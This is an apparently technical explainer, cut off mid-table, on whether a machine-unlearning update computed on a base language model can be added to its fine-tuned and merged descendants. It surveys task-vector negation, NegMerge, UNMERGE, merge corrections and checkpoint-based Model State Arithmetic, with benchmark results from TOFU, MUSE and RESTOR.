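# Transferring an unlearning update from a base model to its fine-tuned descendants

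## What would it mean for a fine-tuned copy to forget what its base forgot?

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model. Most research on it deals with one model held by one developer. But other people download openly released models, modify them and share the results, and correcting the original doesn't change those copies. One proposed remedy is to compute the correction once, on the original, and add it to each copy.

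Suppose a company trains a language model on text that includes one woman's leaked medical records, then publishes the model. A hospital adapts it to write discharge letters, a law firm adapts it to summarise contracts, and a game studio adapts it to write dialogue. Later a hobbyist combines all three into a fourth model and publishes that too. The woman then asks the company to delete her data. The company can update its own model, but it does not control the other four, and any of them may still retain what the original learned from her records.

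A model here means its weights, a long list of numbers (several billion in a mid-sized language model) that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts its training text well. The original is the base model, and its weights are θ0. Fine-tuning continues training from θ0 on a smaller, specialised dataset. The hospital's weights are then θp = θ0 + Δp, where Δp is the change from fine-tuning. The simplest form of merging needs no training; the hobbyist averages the three sets of weights, number by number. All four models are descendants of the base, and the people who have them are their holders. Every descendant started from θ0, which already contained the influence of the woman's records, so the hospital can be affected without ever having seen those records.

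### The unlearning update

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, points out that this reading is still debated. It also explains that deleting the woman's data from a model is harder than deleting it from a database, where somebody can find and remove the row that holds her record, because the model doesn't keep her data in any particular weights.

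A developer can split the training data into a forget set (her records) and a retain set (everything else), then train a new model on the retain set alone. This is exact retraining, and it is usually far too expensive to repeat for every request, even when requests are handled in batches. Approximate unlearning is a cheap substitute in which the developer edits the existing weights, hoping to get close to the model that retraining would have produced. The edit is often a short period of extra training that makes the model worse on the forget set while keeping its performance on the retain set steady.

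Subtract the base's weights before this edit from its weights afterwards, and the difference is the unlearning update, u. The proposal for descendants is then one line of arithmetic:

new weights = θp + αu

The scaling coefficient α sets how strongly to apply the update. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) state the proposal in this form, with α equal to 1, in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. They had in mind a company that fine-tunes its own model, or does so on customers' behalf, and keeps control of the weights throughout, which is a narrower use than the woman's case.

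### The reference descendant

Whether the sum θp + αu has forgotten anything depends on what it ought to resemble. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, a paper on proving that personal devices have carried out a deletion, give the clearest answer. Write P for the holder's fine-tuning procedure and Dp for the holder's data, so that θp = P(θ0; Dp). Now imagine retraining the base on the retain set, which gives weights θr, and then running the same procedure on the same data from there:

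θref = P(θr; Dp)

This is the reference descendant, the model the hospital would have today if the woman's records had never been in the base's training data. Likewise, the reference for the merge is the average of three models, each fine-tuned from θr.

A little algebra shows what the proposal is betting on. Let Δr be the change that the hospital's fine-tuning would have made had it started from θr. With α at 1, the gap between the updated descendant and its reference is

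(θp + u) − θref = [(θ0 + u) − θr] + [Δp − Δr]

The first bracket is the error of the unlearning on the base. The second is the error added by copying the update to the descendant. It is zero only if the hospital's fine-tuning would have changed the weights in the same way from either starting point, so perfect unlearning on the base doesn't guarantee perfect unlearning on the descendant.

Models with different weights can give the same answers, so a deletion can be good even if the brackets don't vanish. Maheri and colleagues therefore compare predictions. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible answer and grows as those probabilities differ more. Its average must stay below a tolerance εf on the forget set and below a second tolerance εp on the holder's own data. An untouched copy of the hospital's model might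 well pass on the hospital's data, but it should fail on the forget set if the records affected its predictions.

Normally nobody can build the reference, because the company holds the retain set, the hospital holds the letters, and neither has the other's data. Even if they pooled everything, each deletion would require a full retraining and a repeat of every fine-tuning. Maheri and colleagues therefore leave the reference out of their protocol and use it only in experiments, where they have both datasets.

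Their experiments give direct evidence of what a reference descendant looks like, though only on small models. They took an image classifier trained on ordinary photographs, fine-tuned it on sketches, and chose 33,600 of the original training images to forget. Before any deletion, the fine-tuned classifier scored 89.5% on the forget set and 81.0% on sketches. The reference descendant scored 50.1% and 81.0%. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a small language model on the programming language Rust and asked it to forget part of the Scala code it had learned earlier. The reference's accuracy on the forgotten code was 61.5%, down from 65.3%. Perfect deletion lowered accuracy by only 3.8 points, presumably because the remaining Scala taught the model nearly as much. An update that lowered the score to 20% would seem to have forgotten more, but it would be much further from the reference.

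The definition leaves Dp unchanged, which the woman may not like. If she was also a patient at the hospital and her file is among the discharge letters, the reference descendant has learned about her from that file, and a faithful copy of that model will have too. Removing that information takes a separate request to the hospital.

### Deletion or suppression

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on the overuse of the term "unlearning", would reserve it for deleting a precisely specified dataset, with success judged by how close the result is to a model retrained without that data. The match can be exact, meaning that the unlearning procedure yields the same distribution of models as retraining, or approximate, within a stated distance. Much of the research published as unlearning does not aim to match a retrained model. They count training a model to refuse certain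 questions, lowering the probability of certain sentences, overwriting a fact and filtering the output as different tasks. These methods control behaviour, and somebody has to decide as a matter of policy which behaviour is unwanted.

Their best example is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If the developer makes the model fail on those problems, a test on the forget set will show success. But if the solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, it still has that extra skill, so the data still influences it. Deletion in the strict sense would remove the extra skill, to the extent that a model retrained without the solutions would lack it.

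Deletion can also work without keeping the information out of a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues stress that removing data gives no guarantee about outputs, because a model can arrive at the same content from other sources. If a local newspaper once wrote about the woman's illness and the article is in the retain set, the reference descendant may describe her illness accurately. She may well feel that the deletion failed, even though it worked.

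In the survey *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models that generate text or images should not be judged against a retrained model. They give three reasons: a retrained model is seldom available, having similar weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping content out of the outputs, and information can survive in paraphrases and associations after the exact wording has gone. They propose defining the goal as suppressing the target under many kinds of query while changing little else. Yoon and colleagues respond to the first objection by separating how a goal is defined from whether it is feasible. They argue that a researcher who can't retrain should either name a substitute for the retrained model and say what it approximates, or claim only suppression.

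For a request about particular records, Yoon and colleagues seem to be right, since only a comparison with the retrained reference shows what difference those records made. The survey's goal fits cases where the content is unwanted wherever it came from, such as instructions for making a weapon. The difference also matters in practice when weights are released, because the people who hold descendants are the ones who fine-tune models. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the test, which is to fine-tune the model on harmless data and see whether the forgotten content comes back. Unlearned models tend to recover it, while a retrained model ideally has nothing to recover.

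The experiment that uses the exact formula provides evidence that a transferred update suppresses knowledge, but not that it deletes it. McKinney and colleagues added their update to fine-tuned models and measured accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Their forget set is a body of documents on the subject, chosen without knowing which training data gave the model its knowledge, and they have no retrained model to compare with. They say that they offer no formal guarantees and that their setting does not cover people withdrawing their data. Maheri and colleagues did compare an edited descendant with its proper reference, but their edit sets chosen weights to zero and then adjusts the others, which is a different operation from adding u. A transferred update could be called approximate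 deletion if somebody showed that it brings a descendant close to its reference on the forget set and on the holder's data, but it cannot achieve exact deletion.

### The measurements

Forget accuracy is how well a model does on the forget set, measured either as the share of questions it answers correctly or as the overlap between its text and the true text, often scored with ROUGE. The target is the reference's score. Retained utility is performance on everything else. For a descendant, this includes general ability and the skill the holder fine-tuned it for, and the two can change independently.

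Membership inference tests whether an outsider can tell that an example was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on text they have trained on, so the attacker looks for unusually small errors. Researchers usually report the attack's AUC, which measures how well it ranks training examples above others, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Unlearning can fail this test by leaving the error so small that the record still looks like training data, or by raising it so high that the record stands out as something a developer tried to erase. The test is informative only if the attack worked before unlearning. In the image experiment of Maheri and colleagues, the AUC was just 54.0% before unlearning, so a fall to 50% afterwards is weak evidence of forgetting.

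TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the benchmark with the cleanest reference. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the model can't have met them anywhere else, and fine-tuning a second model on the other authors alone is cheap. For each question about a forgotten author they compute a truth ratio:

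truth ratio = average probability of several wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact original phrasing. Forget quality is then the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two distributions, here the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of the reference. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so that one very bad score pulls down the whole.

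None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried worked well; even with only two authors to forget, forget quality stayed below 0.05. By 2026, McKinney and colleagues had reached 0.87 for ten authors and 0.85 for twenty, with utility slightly below the reference's. These results are encouraging for the first bracket in the algebra above, but the truth ratio doesn't measure the text a model generates. When asked in which genre one forgotten author writes, the retrained model gave a fluent, invented answer (horror), while the unlearned model produced a garbled name and then repeated "Hina" over and over.

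Researchers still use the benchmark. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) computes forget quality over all deletion requests so far, which penalises a method if previously deleted information resurfaces, and *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both TOFU and MUSE. However, Yoon and colleagues name later papers that drop the reference model and only count failures to reproduce the answers, which tests for suppression rather than deletion.

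*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on real text, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of its six criteria concern the person whose data is being removed. They test whether the model can continue a passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and whether membership inference reveals that the data was used in training. The other three concern the developer, and cover retained utility and how well the method handles larger forget sets and successive requests. The privacy score is the membership inference attack's AUC on the unlearned model minus its AUC on a retrained model, divided by the latter. The target is zero; negative values mean too little forgetting and positive values too much.

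The scores in the table show why a forget accuracy of zero should raise suspicion. Gradient ascent is a crude method that trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. All figures are ROUGE scores out of 100.

| Model | News: continues forgotten text | News: answers on forgotten text | News: answers on retained text | Books: continues forgotten text | Books: answers on forgotten text | Books: answers on retained text |
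|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The retrained model still gets about a third of the maximum score on questions about news it never saw. The model unlearned with gradient ascent scores about zero on all questions, because the method has wrecked it.

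TOFU and MUSE provide only indirect evidence about descendants, because in both benchmarks the experimenter fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then applies unlearning to that same model. In the woman's case, somebody else trains the model on other data before the deletion request arrives. To test a transferred update, an experimenter has to add that stage and build a second reference model that has also gone through it.

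## How is a forgetting update computed on the base and added to a descendant?

The holder of a descendant adds one number to each weight. The developer has to supply those numbers, and researchers have two methods for computing them. One starts by making the base model forget, and the other starts by training it on the forget set again.

### Unlearning the base and taking the difference

In the first recipe, the developer runs unlearning on the base model, which gives weights θu. The holder then adds α times the difference u = θu − θ0 to the descendant's weights θp.

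If a weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.44 after unlearning, its entry in u is −0.06. If the hospital's fine-tuning had moved that weight to 0.53, adding the update with α set to 1 changes it to 0.47. The hospital repeats this addition for every weight, without running any training or seeing the forget set.

Because θp = θ0 + Δp, the result at α = 1 is also θu + Δp, the unlearned base plus the hospital's own changes. If the hospital kept its fine-tuning as a low-rank adapter (a small pair of matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix), it can therefore get the same weights by downloading the unlearned base and attaching the old adapter.

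On the base, an α of 1 gives the model that the developer tested, so 1 is the obvious default. It may not suit a particular descendant, so a careful holder would test a few values.

### Learning the forget set and subtracting

The second recipe needs no unlearning method at all. The developer fine-tunes the base on the forget set in the ordinary way, which makes the model better at it, and calls the result θf. The difference is a forget vector, v, and the holder subtracts it:

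v = θf − θ0

new weights = θp − αv

The sign changes because v is the weight change that makes the model know the forget set better. If the base weight of 0.50 rises to 0.53 during this training, its entry in v is +0.03. With α at 0.8, the hospital subtracts 0.024 from its own weight, which falls from 0.53 to 0.506. A holder who adds v by mistake strengthens the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove. The developer could prevent this mistake by publishing −αv as u, so that holders add u in both recipes.

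Fine-tuning on the forget set moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on that set. Subtracting v from θ0 moves them the opposite way, which should raise the loss and cause forgetting, at least for a short distance. Ordinary training also slows as the loss nears zero, which keeps v fairly short, whereas gradient ascent can keep raising the loss indefinitely. Because a network's loss is not linear in its weights, only an experiment can show how far past θ0 the loss keeps rising.

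### The first negation experiments

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) introduced the subtraction, which they call negation, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They define a task vector as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector improves the model at the task, and subtracting it makes the model worse. Under this definition, a task vector can be applied to any model with the same architecture. In the forgetting experiments, however, they subtracted each vector only from the base on which they had computed it, so the evidence on descendants is indirect.

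They began with three sizes of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short captions. They fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including car models, traffic signs, satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and subtracted each resulting task vector. ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, served as the control task, on which accuracy should not change. For comparison, they also tried gradient ascent and a random vector with the same magnitude as the task vector in every layer.

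They then tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, less abusive. They fine-tuned it on online comments with high toxicity scores, subtracted the vector, and used a classifier to score 1,000 passages from the edited model. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting what comes next. The table gives their results for the largest CLIP model and for GPT-2 Large.

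| Model | CLIP: accuracy on the eight target tasks (%) | CLIP: accuracy on ImageNet (%) | GPT-2: toxic passages (%) | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the target data | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Random vector added | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |

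The random vector lowered ImageNet accuracy as much as the task vector did but removed very little of the target skill, so the forgetting depended on the edit's direction and not just its size. The method worked less well on smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, negation cut the share of toxic passages from 3.7% to 2.5%, while a random vector cut it to 3.2%.

To choose α, Ilharco and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on CLIP and kept the highest one that preserved at least 95% of the base's ImageNet accuracy. For GPT-2, they used steps of 0.1 and allowed perplexity to rise by no more than half a point. Each trial requires an evaluation but no training. The rule uses only control data, so a hospital could apply it with its own discharge letters and a general test of language ability, without seeing the woman's records.

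For deletion, however, the rule is unsuitable because it picks the strongest forgetting that the model can tolerate, whereas the reference descendant may have lost very little. In the largest CLIP model, for example, accuracy on the digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that had never learned digits would guess and score about 10%, so this one must still tell them apart to some extent to be wrong so consistently. Ilharco and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison and were trying to remove skills and habits, so their results are evidence of suppression. The same is true of most later uses of negation, which, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025), include reducing untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination.

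Results also varied between tasks. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes such as churches and towers, accuracy only fell from 68.3% to 50.8%. Ilharco and colleagues suspected that the scenes were too similar to the photographs in ImageNet, but leaving the overlapping classes out of the control task made little difference. They did find that subtraction tends to damage a task more when fine-tuning improves it more. When the base is already good at a task, further training improves it little and the vector's direction is less clear.

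They list this as a limitation, and it could be a serious one for deletion requests. If the base has memorised the woman's records, fine-tuning on them again may barely change the weights in any useful direction. In such cases Ilharco and colleagues recommend running gradient ascent and adding only part of the resulting change, which is the first recipe with α below 1. In their image experiments, this gave a better balance of forgetting and control accuracy than negation did. The very poor gradient-ascent result in the table comes from adding the full change, so it is little evidence of how a smaller α would perform.

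One of their experiments did add vectors from other people's models to their own fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned T5, a text model, on four language tasks. They then tried adding the task vector from each of 427 compatible T5 models on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, and kept the vector and α that did best on validation data. Average performance rose from 78.1 to 78.6. This shows that a fine-tuned model can take a vector from someone else's model without performing worse on average, at least when the experimenter can pick the best of 427. The vectors all added skills, though, so the experiment did not test removal.

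This arithmetic assumes a common starting point. If the law firm had built its model on a different base, entry number 5,000 of u would refer to a weight with an unrelated function. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) state that the changes fine-tuning makes in differently built models share no coordinate system. To transfer a task between such models, they record how fine-tuning changes the match between images and captions rather than how it changes the weights.

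### Improving the forget vector

A developer who fine-tunes on the forget set twice, with different settings, gets two different vectors. Kim, Han and Choe (2025) found in *NegMerge* that accuracy on the forget set after subtraction could differ by up to 15 percentage points depending on those settings. Developers usually try many settings anyway and discard all but the best. Kim and colleagues keep all of them, typically 10 to 30 vectors, and compare them weight by weight. Where every vector has the same sign, they take the average. Where even one disagrees, they enter zero:

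v = (1/n) Σ (vk ⊙ m)

Here vk is the vector from the k-th of n fine-tunes, m is 1 where all the signs agree and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With three fine-tunes, entries of +0.03, +0.01 and +0.02 give +0.02, while +0.03, −0.01 and +0.02 give zero. This assumes that the forget set moves a weight in the same direction in every fine-tune, and that differences in sign come from the training settings.

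On the smallest CLIP model, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell to 20.8%, a modest gain over the 23.6% for the best single vector, with ImageNet accuracy at about 60% in both cases. Kim and colleagues' check on the reasoning is more persuasive. With a vector built from only the entries whose signs disagreed, accuracy at identifying car models stayed at 40.2%, compared with 27.4% for the entries that agreed. Only 5–10% of the final vector's entries are non-zero, while other merging methods change around half of the weights.

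They also tested actual deletion and compared the result with a retrained model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then tried to make it forget a random tenth of its training images.

| Model | Forgotten images (%) | Retained images (%) | New images (%) | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 94.8 | 100.0 | 94.3 | 12.9 |
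| Best single forget vector subtracted | 94.9 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 10.9 |
| NegMerge | 96.6 | 99.2 | 92.7 | 12.9 |

The first three columns are accuracies. The membership inference score is higher when fewer traces of the forgotten images remain, so the goal is to match the retrained model's 12.9. NegMerge comes closer to the retrained model overall, though the single vector is closer on the forgotten images themselves. NegMerge did less well on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes. Its accuracy on retained images fell to 76.0%, compared with 100.0% for the retrained model. It also forgot too little, still recognising 71.9% of the forgotten images, compared with 63.6% after retraining.

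Kim and colleagues subtracted each vector only from the model they had computed it for. They expect the method to work on language models but did not test it on any. A vector that changes only one weight in ten might conflict less often with the hospital's own changes, which would make it useful for descendants, but this is a guess.

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) avoids fine-tuning on the forget set. It starts from the fact that each training step changes a layer's weights along the inputs it receives. If the inputs from forget examples lie in a few characteristic directions, most of what the layer learned from those examples should lie in those directions too.

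The procedure first runs forget and retain examples through the model and records the inputs to each layer. For each set, it finds a small number of directions that capture most of those inputs. It then splits off a forget component F from the layer's total training change τ by minimising

‖(τ − F)Pf‖² + λ‖F Pr‖² + γ‖F‖²

where Pf keeps only the part of an input that lies along the forget directions, and Pr does the same for the retain directions. The first term is small when whatever remains after removing F has little effect on forget inputs. The second penalises an F that affects retain inputs, and the third keeps F small in general. Finally the method subtracts αF from the layer. For a model trained from scratch, Tang and colleagues count the weights themselves as τ, so a developer could apply the method to a base as well as to a fine-tuned model.

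The second term distinguishes the method from plain negation. Let σ be the cosine of the angle between a forget direction and the retain directions. At the exact minimum, F contains a fraction 1/(1 + γ + λσ²) of the training change along that forget direction. For example, with γ = 0 and λ = 9, F contains all of the change along a direction specific to the forget set (σ = 0) and a tenth of the change along a direction shared by both sets (σ = 1).

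Tang and colleagues made image classifiers forget groups of five related classes, such as trees, and averaged the results over three groups. In models that started from pretrained weights, the best version of their method left accuracy at 0.1% on the forgotten classes and 79.3% on new images of the remaining classes, close to the retrained model's 0.0% and 80.5%. Negation left accuracy at 2.3% and 72.8%, and NegMerge, at 3.4% and 73.5%, had almost no advantage over negation. In a preliminary test on TOFU with a three-billion-parameter language model, Tang and colleagues' method reached a forget quality of 0.13, against 0.09 for the best other method they ran, and nearly matched the utility of a model never trained on the forgotten authors.

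The method is poorly suited to forgetting individual records. When Tang and colleagues tried to make a classifier forget half of the images in each tree class, accuracy fell on the other half as well, because the method removes what the examples have in common. When the images to forget were selected at random, it did almost nothing. The woman's records probably fall somewhere in between. They are all about one person, like the questions about one TOFU author, but much of their vocabulary would appear in anybody's medical file. Tang and colleagues can at least measure before editing whether the forget directions are distinct enough that the method might work.

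They too subtracted the result only from the model they had analysed. A developer could compute αF on the base and send it to the hospital, but the directions would come from the inputs to the base's layers, which may differ somewhat from the inputs the hospital's layers now receive. Recomputing the directions on the hospital's model would require giving the hospital the woman's records. Two other refinements are more relevant to this problem. Model State Arithmetic takes its vector from one training checkpoint and applies it to another, and per-parameter weighting replaces the single α with a separate factor for each weight.

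### Merged descendants

The hobbyist who averaged three models may wonder whether the merge needs the update three times, once for each parent. It needs it once. Writing the parents as A, B and C,

(θA + θB + θC)/3 = θ0 + (ΔA + ΔB + ΔC)/3

so the average contains the whole of the base exactly once, along with a third of each parent's own changes. Updating all three parents and averaging them again would give the same weights as adding u directly to the merge.

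Things are different if a parent had already received the update. Suppose that the hospital, A, applied u before the hobbyist downloaded its model, and the other two did not. The average then contains u/3, and the hobbyist must add the missing 2u/3. For the weight from the earlier example, where u is −0.06:

| | A (hospital) | B (law firm) | C (game studio) | Average | Still to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
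| No parent updated | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| A already updated | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.50 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

Adding the full update in the second case would give 0.44, a third more forgetting than the developer intended. When the parents have unequal shares in the average, the rule is to add (1 − s)u, where s is the combined share of the parents that already have the update. For example, if one updated parent makes up half the merge, half of u is missing.

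Other merging formulas need different corrections. Many people add up the parents' changes and scale the sum, which gives θ0 + β(ΔA + ΔB + ΔC). Ilharco and colleagues found values of β between 0.3 and 0.5 close to the best in many cases. If β is 0.4 and the hobbyist measures every parent's change from the original base, each updated parent adds 0.4u to the merge. With one updated parent, the merge still needs 0.6u. With three, it contains 1.2u, so the hobbyist should subtract 0.2u. But if the hobbyist measures the updated parents' changes from the updated base and then adds them to the original base, the update cancels out and the merge needs all of u. The hobbyist can't tell from the finished weights which of these happened, so they have to know how the merge was made and which version of each parent went into it.

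For some merges, no value of α works. TIES-merging, for example, drops the smallest changes and chooses the sign of each weight based on the parents' combined changes, so u may be fully present in one weight and absent from the next. It is then safest to get updated parents and repeat the merge.

We can calculate how much of u the merged weights contain, but that doesn't establish whether the merged model has forgotten anything, because averaging networks' weights does not necessarily average their outputs. There is some encouraging evidence from image classifiers. When Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of two fine-tuned CLIP models, the result was nearly as accurate as averaging the two models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.99 across pairs. They did not test whether forgetting persists after a merge.

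### Removing one contributor exactly

Suppose now that the law firm, and not the woman, wants its data out of the hobbyist's model. This is a much easier request. The firm's contracts entered the merge through one identifiable set of weights, and the hobbyist can take that set out again:

(3 × average − θB)/2 = (θA + θC)/2

The result is the merge that would have existed if the firm had never taken part, so the deletion is exact. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) build a system on this principle in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*. They fine-tune the same base separately for each contributor, merge the results and discard the separate models. To delete a contributor's data, they repeat that contributor's fine-tuning to recover the same weights, then subtract them. This requires the same random seed, software and hardware, and the contributor's data must still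 be available.

Merging hundreds of models usually works poorly. When Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, each trained on one TOFU author, the result did no better than the untrained starting point. To address this, they developed SIFT-Masks, which randomly assigns each weight a direction, up or down, before training. During fine-tuning, each contributor may move a weight only in its assigned direction. The system stores a mask for each contributor that records which weights moved, and applies it to the merged changes when serving that contributor. On the TOFU authors, this raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.09 to 0.94.

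Earlier masking methods computed each mask partly from the merged model, so when one contributor left, the model changed and every remaining mask had to be rebuilt. With 500 contributors, that meant retraining the other 499, which took 9,980 training steps. A SIFT mask depends only on its own contributor's data and the random directions, so one deletion takes 20 steps. Kuo and colleagues' largest test merged models from 2,500 Reddit users and reached 82% accuracy with 3 GB of storage. Keeping a separate adapter for every user reached 86% but took 95 GB.

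None of this helps the woman, and Kuo and colleagues say their method cannot remove data from the pretrained base. Her records were mixed with all the other data when the base was trained, so they have no separate vector and the developer has to estimate one. The hobbyist, by contrast, can recover the law firm's contribution exactly.

A merged model may need both kinds of removal, in which case the hobbyist has to recalculate the shares. If only the hospital's model had the update and the law firm's model is removed, the remaining average contains u/2, and the hobbyist must add another u/2. If the hospital's model is removed instead, this also removes the update, and the hobbyist must add all of u.

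## What happened when an update from one checkpoint was applied to another?

Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints, mainly so they can resume after a crash. Researchers can use these checkpoints to study transfer without having to obtain a model that a hospital or law firm, for example, has fine-tuned. They compute an unlearning update on one checkpoint, apply it to a later one, and measure what the later model has forgotten.

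Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, ran the largest set of such experiments. Their method, Model State Arithmetic (MSA), subtracts a forget vector, but computes it on an older model. The developer goes back to a checkpoint from before the model met the forget set, fine-tunes that checkpoint on the forget set, and takes the change in weights as v. The developer then subtracts v from the final model:

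new weights = final weights − αv + βr

The last term is optional. The retain vector r comes from fine-tuning on a retain-set sample no larger than the forget set, and β scales r.

Ilharco and colleagues computed their vectors on the same model they were editing. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this works poorly for deletion because that model, unlike an older checkpoint, has already learned the forget set, so further training on that set gives a noisy estimate of the data's effect.

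### How old can the checkpoint be?

The researchers tested this on OLMo-2-7B because its developers release intermediate checkpoints. They started from a version trained on about 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), fine-tuned it separately on three benchmarks, and tried to make each resulting model unlearn part of its benchmark. The forget vectors came from five checkpoints, ranging from one trained on 500 billion tokens to the model just before benchmark training.

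The task on TOFU was to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. Word overlap is a poor measure here because an answer can copy the phrasing of the truth and still get the fact wrong, so the language model GPT-4o judged each answer instead. It chose the closest match from the true answer, the retrained model's answer and several false answers. It agreed with a human on 96% of the 200 judgments checked.

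MUSE-Books has 29 books, four of which the model should forget. The third benchmark, RESTOR, trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things until it loses some of what it knew. Successful unlearning should restore that knowledge and raise accuracy on RESTOR's 1,051 questions, so a method can't pass by badly damaging the model.

| OLMo-2-7B | TOFU: avoids the true answer (%) | TOFU: matches the retrained model (%) | TOFU: retained authors (%) | RESTOR: accuracy (%) | MUSE: retained books (out of 100) | MUSE: privacy score (target 0) |
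|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 19 | 14 | 94 | 37.6 | 62 | −100 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 99 | 99 | 100 | 49.8 | 67 | 0 |
| Vector from 500 billion tokens | 78 | 31 | 64 | 45.7 | 51 | 56 |
| Vector from 2,207 billion | 76 | 40 | 85 | 46.2 | 45 | 74 |
| Vector from 3,691 billion | 83 | 44 | 85 | 47.3 | 63 | 28 |
| Vector from 3,859 billion | 82 | 45 | 83 | 47.6 | 59 | 23 |
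| Vector from just before benchmark training | 84 | 42 | 82 | 47.8 | 65 | 15 |
| Vector from the final model itself | 53 | 26 | 82 | 38.5 | 48 | −84 |

The last row supports their suspicion. A vector computed on the model that already knew the data removed much less of it.

On TOFU, checkpoints from the last few hundred billion tokens did about as well as the newest, but with the older 500-billion-token checkpoint the model lost a third of its knowledge of the authors it was supposed to keep. On RESTOR, even that checkpoint recovered two thirds of the lost accuracy, compared with 84% for the newest. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that misinformation moves the weights in an unusually distinctive direction, which even an early checkpoint can capture. If that's right, the woman's leaked records are probably more like TOFU, because they resemble a great deal of other medical text.

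The privacy scores for old checkpoints are worse than the paper's comparison implies. With the vector from the checkpoint at 2,207 billion tokens, a membership inference attack ranked forgotten text above unseen text only 4% of the time, compared with 45% for the retrained model. The paper counts this as matching or beating the retrained model, but an attacker could reverse the ranking and place the forgotten books above unseen text about 96% of the time.

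Other unlearning methods, run directly on the final OLMo model, each had a clear weakness. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on text it should forget, avoided the true TOFU answer 92% of the time and scored 94% on retained authors, but matched the retrained model only 8% of the time. It often refuses to answer questions about forgotten authors, and Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal who was in the forget set. On MUSE, RMU came much closer to MSA, scoring −18 on privacy and 64 on retained books.

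MSA did even better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It raised accuracy on RESTOR from 44.3% to 64.0%, while no other method exceeded 49.2%. A model never trained on the misinformation scored 64.8%.

Two choices by Rezaei and colleagues weaken these results somewhat. They chose α and β with a validation score that rewards matching the answers of the retrained model, which a real developer wouldn't have. They also moved TOFU's official forget quality metric to an appendix because they found it too sensitive, and MSA doesn't always do best on it. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, RMU reached 0.94 and MSA at most 0.28.

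### Moving ordinary unlearning updates

Those experiments all subtract a forget vector. In an appendix, Rezaei and colleagues instead tested the original proposal for descendants. They ran five standard unlearning methods on an earlier model, took each method's change in weights as u, and added αu to a later model, searching for the best α each time.

The later model was the one-billion-parameter Llama after training on all the TOFU authors. The updates came from two of its ancestors: its immediate parent, which had been tuned to follow instructions, and the pretrained model before that. The unlearning method NPO lowers the probability of the forget answers with a loss designed not to diverge as gradient ascent does. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SatImp reweights the loss, and UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of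 its own predictions.

| Method | Retained authors: run directly | Retained authors: update from parent | Retained authors: update from pretrained model | Utility: run directly | Utility: update from parent | Utility: update from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| RMU | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GradDiff | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
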